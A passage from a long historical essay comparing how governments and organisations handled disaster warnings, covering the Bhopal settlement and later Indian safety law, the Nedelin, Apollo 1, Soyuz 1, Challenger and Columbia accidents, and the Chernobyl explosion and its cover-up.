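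These results are a poor test of whether voters punish leaders for disasters, because two of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards had murdered her on 31 October and sympathy for her party was enormous. Many voters may also have blamed the American company. But the leaders who had ignored the warnings faced no visible consequences, so the results gave politicians little evidence that preventing disasters would benefit them.

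### Settlement, convictions and the abandoned site

In March 1985 the Indian parliament made the government the sole legal representative of the victims. The government tried to sue in New York, where it argued that India's courts were inadequate for such a case, while Union Carbide's lawyers praised them. The American judge sent the case to India in 1986. The government demanded $3.3 billion but in February 1989 settled for $470 million, without consulting the survivors. Union Carbide's shares rose 7% on the news. Divided equally among the 570,000 awards made by 2003, the settlement would come to about $820 each before interest.

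Police arrested Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, when he visited Bhopal four days after the leak, but they released him the same day and he never returned to face charges. In 1996 the Supreme Court reduced the charges against the Indian defendants from culpable homicide to causing death by negligence, which carried at most two years in prison. In June 2010 a court convicted Union Carbide India and seven Indian managers, and sentenced each manager to two years in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees, about $2,100. The managers appealed, and Amnesty International reported in 2024 that none had served the sentence.

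Later in 2010 the government asked the Supreme Court to reopen the settlement and add up to about $1.7 billion. The court refused in March 2023 and criticised the government for never buying the insurance for victims that the court had called for in 1991. The legal process thus failed the survivors partly because the state, which had taken over their claims, represented them badly.

In January 2025 the authorities moved 337 tonnes of hazardous waste from the abandoned factory to a disposal plant at Pithampur, which had burned it by June, according to IANS's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march, demand justice* (2026). Amnesty International estimates that thousands of tonnes remain buried in and around the site. Malviya (2026), in *Bhopal gas tragedy*, reports that survivors' groups want an independent study of the soil and groundwater before the state builds a memorial there. About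 150,000 victims are still receiving treatment, and Sharma (2026), in *Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, cites a committee's finding that 92% of posts in the hospitals that treat them are vacant.

### Institute and the American right to know

After Bhopal, inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent six months checking the MIC unit at Institute, and Union Carbide spent at least $5 million improving it. In August 1985, soon after production resumed, a cloud of aldicarb oxime, a different pesticide ingredient, escaped from the same site. It sent 134 people to hospital, according to Scientific American's *Bhopal at 30*. The inspectors had concentrated on the chemical that caused the Bhopal disaster, much as nuclear regulators before 1979 had concentrated on large pipe breaks.

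Although nobody died, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act within fourteen months, in October 1986. The Act required companies to report their hazardous chemicals and releases, and local authorities to plan for emergencies. In 1990 Congress created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents and ordered new rules on process safety. These rules took effect from 1992 and require companies to analyse hazards, train workers and investigate near misses. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes these laws as part of the response to Bhopal.

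India legislated just as quickly. Parliament passed the Environment Protection Act in 1986 and strengthened the Factories Act in 1987, and the government issued rules on chemical emergencies in 1996. Eckerman and Børsen argue that the authorities enforced few of the new laws, while the central and state governments blamed each other. A similar law had more effect in the United States because it had more money, more inspectors and courts that could make a company pay heavily.

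The hazard persisted under American law too. The Institute plant kept storing MIC under later owners, and in 2008 an explosion near one of the tanks killed two workers. Bayer, which then owned the plant, gave up MIC only in 2011. But the comparison between Institute and Bhopal is still useful because both plants belonged to the same company, used similar designs and were in democracies. The difference in their safety must therefore have come mostly from wealth, enforcement and the company's double standard.

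### Indian enforcement since 2020

In May 2020 styrene vapour escaped from a tank at the LG Polymers factory in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, and killed 12 people. Styrene, like MIC, can react with itself and overheat if it gets too warm. The tank's cooling and temperature monitoring were inadequate, and the factory's sirens did not warn the neighbours. The company had admitted a year earlier that it lacked a valid environmental clearance, but officials had let it keep operating.

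The response was much faster than in 1984. India's environmental court ordered the company to deposit 500 million rupees the day after the leak, and police arrested its chief executive within two months. Prevention has improved much less. In June 2025 an explosion at the Sigachi pharmaceutical factory near Hyderabad killed more than 40 workers.

Parliament passed a new safety code to replace the Factories Act in 2020, but the government did not bring it into force until November 2025. The code provides for larger fines and random inspections assigned by computer, which may make bribery harder. However, it doubles the number of workers a workplace needs to count as a factory, from 10 to 20 if it uses power, and it gives inspectors the added job of advising employers. The code still covers large chemical plants, but it will not make them safer unless the states hire enough inspectors who understand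 chemistry.

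## Rocket launches under deadline pressure, from Nedelin in 1960 to Challenger in 1986

A rocket launch has a set date, officials must approve it, and engineers can object beforehand, so it is easier to see how the date affected their judgement. At Bhopal, by contrast, the danger grew over years, and no manager had to decide at a fixed hour whether to go ahead.

### The R-16 explosion at Baikonur

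The R-16 was a Soviet intercontinental missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* explains that the R-16's predecessor needed liquid oxygen, which crews had to load just before launch. The R-16 used propellants that could stay in the tanks for days, but they were corrosive and ignited as soon as they mixed.

Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted a successful flight before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The previous target had been July 1961, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*.

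RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* uses memoirs and archives to reconstruct what followed. Crews at Baikonur, the test site in Kazakhstan, fuelled the rocket on 23 October and found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute. Then a faulty control panel burst the wrong membranes, the seals that kept propellant out of the engine pipes. Without them the rocket could stand fuelled for two days at most. No procedure existed for draining it, and the propellants would have left it unfit for another attempt. General Konstantin Gerchik, the site's commander, later said his team had proposed draining it anyway. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* reports that Nedelin refused.

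Technicians replaced valves and an electrical distributor on a fuelled rocket. The rules required everyone without a task to leave, but about 250 people were around the pad on the evening of 24 October 1960. Nedelin sat in a chair less than 20 metres from the rocket. Eyewitnesses recalled that the Kremlin called him at least twice that day to ask when the rocket would fly.

The rocket's onboard sequencer switched on its systems in a set order. After tests, technicians had left the sequencer in the position it would reach after launch. By the time anyone noticed, the batteries were on and the second stage's membranes had burst, so only one valve separated the propellants from the engine. Turning the sequencer back to zero opened that valve. The second-stage engine fired into the full tank beneath it, about half an hour before the planned launch. Many people died at once, and others died trying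 to get past the fence or across melting tar. The missile's chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, survived because he had left to smoke a cigarette.

The death toll of the 1960 Nedelin disaster is still uncertain. An official list from that week records 74 people killed at the pad. RussianSpaceWeb adds 16 who died of their injuries and two soldiers found later, for a total of 92. In 1994 a Russian state commission counted 78, and The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150.

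Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to tell the same story. Officials at first would not tell doctors at the local hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors. Union Carbide's doctors were later almost as unhelpful in Bhopal.

Leonid Brezhnev, who led the inquiry, told the staff that it would punish nobody because the guilty "had been punished already". This was humane, and it may have made witnesses franker. The inquiry blamed a flaw in the control system and managers who were too confident in the rocket. The conclusions that RussianSpaceWeb quotes do not mention the anniversary. The inquiry wanted test launches to resume in November, but the R-16 did not fly until 2 February 1961.

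An Italian news agency had reported the explosion by December 1960, but Western writers long believed that a Mars rocket had blown up. One of them recalls in Encyclopedia Astronautica that he had given up hope of ever learning the truth. In April 1989, the magazine *Ogonyok* published the first account in the official Soviet press. The article blamed the race to catch up with the Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*.

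The deadline and Nedelin's rank explain his decision better than indifference to other people's lives, since he shared the danger and died of it. He chaired the commission in charge of the tests, commanded the forces that would receive the missile, and was the superior of the general responsible for safety at the site, so nobody at the pad could order him to leave.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union both lost crews in new spacecraft while racing to the Moon. President Kennedy had promised an American landing by the end of the decade. On 27 January three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not open it against the rising pressure. A NASA review in 1965 had criticised the manufacturer's workmanship,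 but Congress learned of it only after the fire, when Senator Walter Mondale asked about it.

On 24 April 1967 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. All three earlier uncrewed test launches had gone badly wrong, which was enough warning of the danger. But no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, and the country's leaders wanted a success in the revolution's fiftieth year. A popular story that engineers had listed 203 defects before the launch rests on one person's recollection from much later.

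The two programmes then responded in similar ways. NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed flammable materials, added nitrogen to the cabin air on the pad, and waited 20 months before flying a crew again. Soviet engineers corrected the parachute system, flew several uncrewed Soyuz craft, and waited 18 months. The Soviet government announced Komarov's death within a day but did not disclose the failed tests.

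Secrecy may have mattered more in the case of Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut who died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber in March 1961. The Soviet authorities did not disclose his death until 1986. Earlier disclosure might have made NASA more careful, but American laboratories had already had their own oxygen fires.

### Challenger's cold seals

The space shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings about 7 millimetres thick. In about the first six-tenths of a second after ignition, the pressure inside bent the joint and widened the gap that the rings had to fill. A warm ring springs back quickly enough to keep the gap closed, but a cold one stays squashed.

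The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that a compressed rubber sealing ring recovered its shape five times as fast at 24°C as at −1°C. On the morning of 28 January 1986, the air at the Florida launch site was 2°C, about 8 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The booster joint that failed was at about −2°C. Smoke came from it less than a second after ignition, and flame appeared at 58 seconds. The flame reached the shuttle's fuel tank, and the vehicle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. All seven people on board died.

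NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly because its bid was the cheapest. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre that managed the boosters, objected to the joint years before the shuttle flew. In 1978 one of their memos warned that a poor seal could lead to "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission traced what happened next:

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
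| 1977 | a test shows the joint opening under pressure instead of closing | Marshall engineers ask for a redesign, Thiokol sees no serious problem |
| November 1981 | hot gas eats 1.3 mm into a ring on the second flight | the top-level review before the next flight hears nothing of it |
| December 1982 | NASA accepts that the second ring may not work as a backup | NASA waives its own rule requiring one |
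| February 1984 | gas damages rings on the tenth flight | managers judge some erosion acceptable |
| January 1985 | soot passes the main rings at 12°C, the coldest launch so far | flights continue |
| July 1985 | inspectors find damage to a backup ring | Marshall restricts launches, then waives the restriction six times in a row |

The case for accepting O-ring erosion in 1984 was weak. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode an O-ring by at most 2.3 millimetres, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal after losing 2.4 millimetres.

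The flight records before Challenger's last launch gave good reason to wait for a warmer day, though they did not prove that cold made joint damage more likely. Joints between segments had been damaged on all three launches below 16°C but on only four of the 21 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all three cold launches would be among the seven with damage was about 2%. But all three came after NASA had raised the pressure of a leak test, which made damage more likely. Among the 15 flights after that change, the chance is about 4%.

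### The teleconference of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard how cold the night would be and arranged a telephone conference with NASA. At first they suggested delaying the launch only until noon or the afternoon. That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 12°C, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

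According to the Presidential Commission's transcripts, George Hardy of Marshall replied that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight. He also said something about having to wait until April. Mulloy later complained that people quoted this remark out of context, but it shows what worried him, since a minimum launch temperature of 12°C would have stopped many winter launches.

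Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with a sketch and photographs of soot from the earlier cold flight. They stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol returned to the call with a recommendation to launch.

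Normally a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but Lund testified that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove this because they had few measurements of cold rings, and the rings had never yet failed completely. The lack of data therefore became a reason to launch when it should have been a reason for caution.

The launch director, Gene Thomas, and the two most senior shuttle managers did not know before the launch that Thiokol had objected. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell them about the objection. Thomas testified that NASA would not have launched if he had known about the temperature limit. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its mind to please a major customer.

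### How dangerous did NASA think the shuttle was?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. Yet 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

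Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. One accident is usually weak evidence about a rare risk, as the reactor figures showed, but these two estimates were so far apart that this one was nearly enough to decide between them. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance was 0.025%. The accident was therefore almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a slightly higher rate than the engineers had estimated.

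Feynman also attacked the managers' use of the term "safety factor". On one flight, hot gas had burned an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to burn at all. Feynman argued that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load has no safety factor, even if the bridge is still standing.

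### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch Challenger for years, argued that most of the people involved had not knowingly broken the rules. They had seen damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it, and found an argument for flying again. After each safe return the damage looked more normal, and the next review started from the new standard. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She used "structural secrecy" for the way layers of an organisation keep people from seeing the whole problem, even if nobody means to hide it.

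The main objection to the theory that engineers came to see burnt seals as normal is that ordinary pressure from managers is enough to explain the launch. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA had projected 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine in 1985 had already strained it. The House Committee on Science and Technology found in its own inquiry that Congress and the administration had helped to create the pressure. Thiokol's managers were facing an impatient customer in NASA. On this view, the theory also fails to account for Boisjoly and Thompson, who plainly did not see burnt seals as normal.

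Vaughan's theory of normalization explains why the joint was still in use in 1986 better than it explains why Thiokol reversed its advice the night before the launch. NASA had accepted the erosion in routine reviews, with written arguments, when no launch was imminent. Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines, where managers stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure and counted only a broken one. Different people worked on the engines, so the habit was not limited to Mulloy's office. But during the teleconference the engineers recognised the danger and said so, and pressure better explains why their managers overruled them.

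### Columbia and the limits of public exposure

The Challenger hearings were public, and NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and the new joint never failed in the shuttle's remaining 110 flights.

The organisation changed less. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and made a hole in its left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during the return on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on many flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Two flights earlier, a piece had dented part of a booster. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The investigators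 found that engineers again had to prove the situation was unsafe. NASA was also trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a part of the International Space Station.

Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The resemblance is hard to dismiss, even though she could be expected to find her own theory confirmed. A similar decline preceded Challenger. The Presidential Commission found that NASA had run an extensive safety programme during the Moon landings and had let it become ineffective by 1986. After both Apollo 1 and Challenger, publicity thus led to a lasting repair of the part that had failed, but caution faded within two decades. American nuclear companies may have kept up their improvements longer because engineers from other companies repeatedly inspected them.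 NASA was the only operator of the shuttle and had no such peers.

### Deadlines, rank and secrecy

A deadline can lead to a reckless launch under either form of government. Engineers at Baikonur and in Utah proposed the safer course, but their superiors refused. The Americans arguably had less excuse, because waiting until the afternoon would have delayed Challenger by a few hours, while the Soviet Union would have lost the R-16 by draining it.

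These cases cannot show how much deadlines raise the risk, since they include only launches that ended badly. NASA had postponed Challenger's flight the day before because of crosswinds. It had firm launch limits for wind but none for the temperature of the joints, so managers decided whether the seals were safe after a late-night argument with engineers. Written limits are not always enough, however, since Nedelin ignored Baikonur's rules for clearing the pad.

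How long launches paused after an accident depended more on the rocket's purpose than on the regime. The R-16, a weapon that Soviet leaders badly wanted, flew about 100 days after the explosion. After fatal accidents with crewed spacecraft in 1967, the Soviet Union and the United States waited almost equally long before launching crews again.

The form of government made more difference to who could object, both before and after the launch. Thiokol could have stopped the launch by standing by its first answer, while nobody at Baikonur had that power over Nedelin. After Challenger, Boisjoly described the pressure on his company in testimony to the commission, which anyone could read. The survivors of the R-16 explosion also knew that the anniversary had mattered, but the Soviet press did not print their account for 28 years. Secrecy kept people outside the programme from asking why the launch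 had to take place before 7 November. The staff at Baikonur knew about the danger despite the secrecy, and another missile accident killed people there on 24 October 1963, three years to the day after the R-16 explosion.

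## Chernobyl, April 1986: known defects, the explosion and the delayed warning

At about 1:24 a.m. on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test of its emergency power supply. The station stood beside the town of Pripyat, about 100 kilometres north of Kyiv. Earlier events at Leningrad, at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl itself had exposed the weaknesses that destroyed the reactor.

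### Warnings from 1975 to 1983

Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct the earliest of these events mainly from memoirs. On 30 November 1975 the crew of Leningrad's unit 1 had cut the reactor to half power to take one of its two turbines offline for repair. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine, and the reactor shut down automatically. The crew restarted it with far too few control rods in the core. A fuel channel burst and radioactive material escaped.

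The ministry's own commission understood that the reactor's design was to blame, but the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. Steinberg's commission, in the IAEA volume, found that the people running other RBMKs never learned the real cause and received only a new rule. Under that rule, crews needed the chief engineer's permission to continue if the control rods in the core were equivalent to fewer than 26 fully inserted rods, and they had to shut the reactor down if the figure fell below 15.

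According to a defence of the Chernobyl operators in Nuclear Engineering International, staff thought the rule was meant to spread power evenly through a very large core. Nobody told them that with few rods inserted, an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, was at the Leningrad station during the accident there, so some knowledge of it may have spread informally. But *Reasons and scale of the accident*, Chornobyl NPP's own account, states that the plant's staff knew practically nothing about the Leningrad accident.

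On 9 September 1982 a fuel channel burst in Chernobyl's unit 1 during a trial start after repairs. The KGB, the Soviet security service, wrote the next day that the plant's technical rooms were not highly contaminated (*Report of KGB’s Governance about the Emergency Stop*, 1982, translated in the UMD Digital Archive). Ukraine's security service, which inherited the KGB's files, describes a significant release, according to the Kyiv Post's *SBU releases part of classified documents about Chornobyl disaster*. The KGB's first message was preliminary and covered only those rooms, which may explain the difference. The energy ministry removed the chief engineer and reprimanded the director, though its investigation never established the cause.

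In November and December 1983, physicists starting up new reactors at Ignalina and at Chernobyl's unit 4, which later exploded, discovered that inserting the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised to change the rods. He also proposed that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 of the 211 rods. He did not change the rods, and nobody put the limit into the operating rules. The limit would have been a weak safeguard anyway, because it allowed a margin of only three to five rods. The IAEA's advisers found a widespread belief that the dangerous combination of conditions would never occur. According to the station, managers at every RBMK plant knew of the discovery, but the operators did not.

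Party officials had received more general warnings. In February 1979, the KGB reported faults in Chernobyl's construction to the Central Committee, according to the UMD Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986). In 1983, officials in Moscow heard that Chernobyl was one of the most dangerous nuclear plants in the country. LB.ua (2026), which draws on the same security archive, complains that such information went to the Party and not to the ministry or specialists.

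### The test and the growing instability

A reactor that loses outside electricity needs power for its pumps until the diesel generators start. The RBMK's designers planned to take this power from the turbine as it slowed down. Chernobyl's unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without a test of this method, and when the station later attempted the test, the voltage fell too quickly. The plant treated the test as mainly electrical and did not consult the reactor's designers. The government's investigators told the Politburo that the plant should have consulted them, but Steinberg's commission found that no rule required this.

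The crew began reducing power early on 25 April. At 2 p.m., with the reactor at half power, the regional grid controller asked them to keep it running. The crew had just disconnected the emergency cooling system for the test, and they left it off for the next 11 hours. This did not contribute to the explosion, but the IAEA's advisers thought it showed how lightly the plant treated its safety systems.

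Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. At steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When the power drops, the existing iodine keeps producing xenon, but fewer neutrons are left to destroy it, so xenon builds up. Operators must then pull out control rods to keep the reaction going.

| Time | Thermal power | Margin, in equivalent rods |
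|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | reduction from full power begins | 31 |
| 07:10 | about 1,500 MW | 13.2 |
| 15:20 | about half of full power | 16.8 |
| 23:10 | reduction resumes | 26 |
| 26 April, 01:22:30 | 200 MW | 8, calculated afterwards |

The long delay mattered mainly because it left the test to the night shift, which took over at midnight and, according to the government's investigators, had not been properly prepared. The delay was not the main reason for the low reactivity margin during the test, because by 23:10 the xenon from the first power reduction had passed its peak and the margin had recovered.

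At 00:28, while the crew were switching between two control systems, power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30. Accounts differ on whether an operator or the equipment was at fault. Xenon built up quickly. The crew pulled out nearly all the control rods to compensate, but could raise the power only to 200 megawatts, below the minimum of 700 in the test programme. No rule forbade running at 200, and they decided to go ahead with the test.

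At this power the reactor was unstable in ways the crew could not see. Water entered the core only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam. Xenon had accumulated in the middle of the core, and the upper and lower halves were behaving almost like two separate reactors. The only detectors useful at such low power were outside the core, halfway up. The computer that calculated the rod margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

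At 1:23:04 the crew shut off steam to the turbine, and the four pumps it powered began to slow. For the next 36 seconds the instruments showed nothing that required action. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later the power passed 530 megawatts. Nuclear Engineering International gives estimates of the peak ranging from 140 to 400 times full power. The fuel broke apart and turned the surrounding water to steam, which burst the channels and lifted the core's cover. The control rods jammed about halfway down. A second explosion, probably of hydrogen, followed.

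### What started the power surge?

Steinberg's commission could not establish why the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, but concluded that the shutdown itself started the power surge. The control rods' graphite sections sped up the reaction in the lower core, and steam then spread the surge to the rest. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute had checked 13 proposed causes, including sabotage, against the instrument records and found only the rod effect consistent with them.

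The institute that designed the reactor insisted that a disturbance in the cooling water must have come first. In its account, the slowing pumps let water boil at the bottom of the core, and the rods made an existing surge worse. The records cannot fully settle this, because the fastest general recording system did not log the reactor's power. But the evidence favours the rods as the cause, since water flow had fallen by only 10 to 15% and there was no sign of rising power before the scram. The designers also had an interest in blaming something other than their rods. The IAEA's advisers thought the scram was probably decisive, but pointed out that any of several faults in the reactor could have caused such an accident.

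The commission suspected that from about half past midnight, the crew could no longer have used the emergency shutdown system without damaging the core. If so, cancelling the test and shutting the reactor down would not have saved it. The operators broke the rule on the rod margin, and they changed the test conditions on the spot when they should have stopped. But several other actions that the first Soviet explanation called violations had broken no rule, and later inquiries revised that explanation.

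### Thirty-six hours in Pripyat

The first reports to Moscow were badly wrong. According to the Wilson Center, the station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, signed one that greatly understated the radiation. The energy ministry reported that the fire was out, that crews were cooling the core and that there was no need to evacuate the town of Pripyat. The ministry's report is in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection from the National Security Archive, an American research group. The collection also includes a letter in which the journalist Vladimir Gubarev told the Central Committee that the radiation in Pripyat had been obvious within an hour, but that local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

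At 8 p.m. on 26 April, Ukraine's government secretly ordered officials to assemble 1,125 buses. The evacuation began the next afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion, and moved about 40,000 of the town's 45,000 people. On 28 April the Politburo heard that radiation in the town was 230 milliroentgen, presumably per hour. At that rate a person outdoors would receive 100 millisieverts in about two days, so the evacuation was late but still useful. It was also much faster than at Kyshtym, where the first villagers waited at least a week. Until the buses came, residents received no official warning to stay indoors.

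### The first announcement and the May Day parade

On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. Swedish experts soon traced it to the Soviet Union. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) includes a CIA memo showing that the agency also first learned of the accident that day, from Sweden.

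The Politburo also met on 28 April. In the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), nobody argues for silence. Gorbachev wanted a quick statement, while Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause panic. But the head of the KGB observed that only "a small circle of people" knew about the accident. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, warned that the Americans would notice the radioactive cloud anyway. The leaders also knew that the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before. They might have made an announcement without the Swedish discovery, but they knew they could not keep the accident secret for long.

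That evening Soviet television announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor and that the government had set up a commission. The announcement gave no advice about food or staying indoors. On 1 May the authorities held the usual parade in Kyiv, with children marching, although radiation in the city had risen the day before. It is still disputed who insisted on holding the parade. Gorbachev did not address the country until 14 May, as *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened* recounts. By then Boris Shcherbina, the commission's head, had accused Western radio stations of spreading false information.

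Sweden restricted certain foods and published what it knew. The Swedish public was not always satisfied, partly because the advice changed as new measurements came in. But unlike most Soviet families, Swedes could use those measurements to decide what to eat.

### Evacuation, food and the clean-up

In May the authorities cleared a 30-kilometre zone around the plant. They moved about 116,000 people in 1986 and more than 200,000 in later years. Some of their decisions exposed people to more radiation. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted dose for the public tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Governments often accept higher doses in an emergency, but the Soviet government did so in secret. In June officials allowed children and pregnant women to return to 237 settlements where they expected the first year's dose to be no more than 100 millisieverts.

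A secret instruction that August recommended mixing contaminated meat with ten times as much clean meat and spreading it around the country in sausages and tins. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya obtained the instruction as a member of parliament in 1991. Diluting the meat reduced the dose to each person who ate it but exposed people far from Chernobyl without their knowledge. A deputy prosecutor-general told Yaroshinskaya that by 1989 farms in the affected areas had produced 47,500 tonnes of meat and 2 million tonnes of milk contaminated above the limits.

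The Soviet government failed to warn its citizens promptly, but it mobilised labour and equipment on a scale that few democracies could have matched. About 600,000 people, known as liquidators, worked on the clean-up between 1986 and 1990. Soldiers took over work near the reactor when radiation disabled remote-controlled machines, and by the end of 1986 military aircraft had flown 18,818 missions. Gorbachev later put the cost at 18 billion roubles.

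### How many people died?

The explosion killed one worker at once, and another died of his injuries within hours. Acute radiation sickness killed 28 more people in the following months, and another person died of a coronary thrombosis. Nuclear Engineering International lists a further 19 deaths between 1987 and 2004 from various causes, not all necessarily related to radiation.

Thyroid cancer is the clearest later effect. As at Windscale, children received radioactive iodine mainly through milk. The deputy prosecutor-general's figures imply that about 27,000 children under seven received thyroid doses above 1 sievert. By 2005 doctors in Belarus, Ukraine and the most contaminated parts of Russia had diagnosed nearly 7,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed before the age of 18, according to the UN's scientific committee on radiation. Screening found some cancers that would have occurred anyway.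 Most patients survived, because the disease is usually treatable.

For other cancers, researchers have to multiply estimated doses by an assumed risk. Savranskaya's collection gives an average dose of 170 millisieverts in 1986 for liquidators near the plant. If all 240,000 who worked there in 1986 and 1987 had received that much, a risk of 5% per sievert would imply about 2,000 deaths. A UN study in 2005 projected 4,000 deaths among the most exposed groups, including evacuees. In 2006 the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues included the small doses received across Europe and projected about 16,000 deaths by 2065 (range 6,700 to 38,000).

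| Category | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion and first hours | 2 | known individuals |
| Acute radiation sickness, 1986 | 28 | known patients |
| Thyroid cancer after childhood exposure, to about 2005 | 9 to 15 | diagnosed cases |
| Cancer in the most exposed groups | about 4,000 | UN projection from doses |
| Cancer across Europe to 2065 | about 16,000 | projection by Cardis and colleagues |
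| All causes, 1990 to 2004 | 200,000 | Greenpeace |

Greenpeace's much higher figure comes from comparing death rates in more and less contaminated regions, which may also differ in poverty, drinking and age. The projections are more reliable, but they are based on the assumption that even tiny doses carry some risk. No health study could detect 16,000 extra deaths among the many millions of Europeans who will die of cancer by 2065.

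### Why nobody corrected the defects

On 3 July 1986 Shcherbina told the Politburo that the operators' mistakes were the main cause of the accident, but that RBMKs were also "potentially dangerous". The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) records that he criticised the designers for putting economic performance first. The energy ministry's governing board had not discussed nuclear safety since 1983. In 1980 the government had ordered training centres for RBMK staff, but none existed. According to the station's own account, the Soviet Union spent less than a tenth as much as the United States on studying the safety of its nuclear plants.

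Shcherbina's figure of 104 emergency shutdowns at Chernobyl from 1981 to 1985 does not suggest that the plant broke down unusually often. Its reactors ran for roughly 16 reactor-years in that period, so each averaged between six and seven shutdowns a year. A typical American reactor had about six automatic scrams a year in the early 1980s, although the two counts may use different definitions. The main difference between the reactors was that scramming an RBMK could, under some conditions, briefly increase its power.

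Less than six weeks after the accident, the industry announced its main technical changes. One was to add absorbers to the core, a step it had long put off to keep electricity cheap. But another, a limit on how far operators could withdraw the rods, would have cost little, so money alone cannot explain why the industry failed to act after 1983.

Secrecy also contributed, because crews at Chernobyl did not know that the same weaknesses had caused an accident at the Leningrad plant. Soviet officials had given other plants a false explanation of that accident, whereas Babcock & Wilcox had only failed to pass on its warning before Three Mile Island. But secrecy between plants cannot explain the failure to act on the 1983 discovery, since physicists made it at Chernobyl's unit 4 and the station's managers knew about it.

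It is harder to show that the country's top leaders knowingly accepted the danger. They had received general warnings about Chernobyl, but there is no sign that anyone had told them about the rods. But they had helped to silence people who might have told them more. In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev 1986), Gorbachev recalls that Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, had been "gagged" after a published discussion in 1979 about building nuclear stations in densely populated areas.

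### Did Chernobyl weaken the Soviet leadership?

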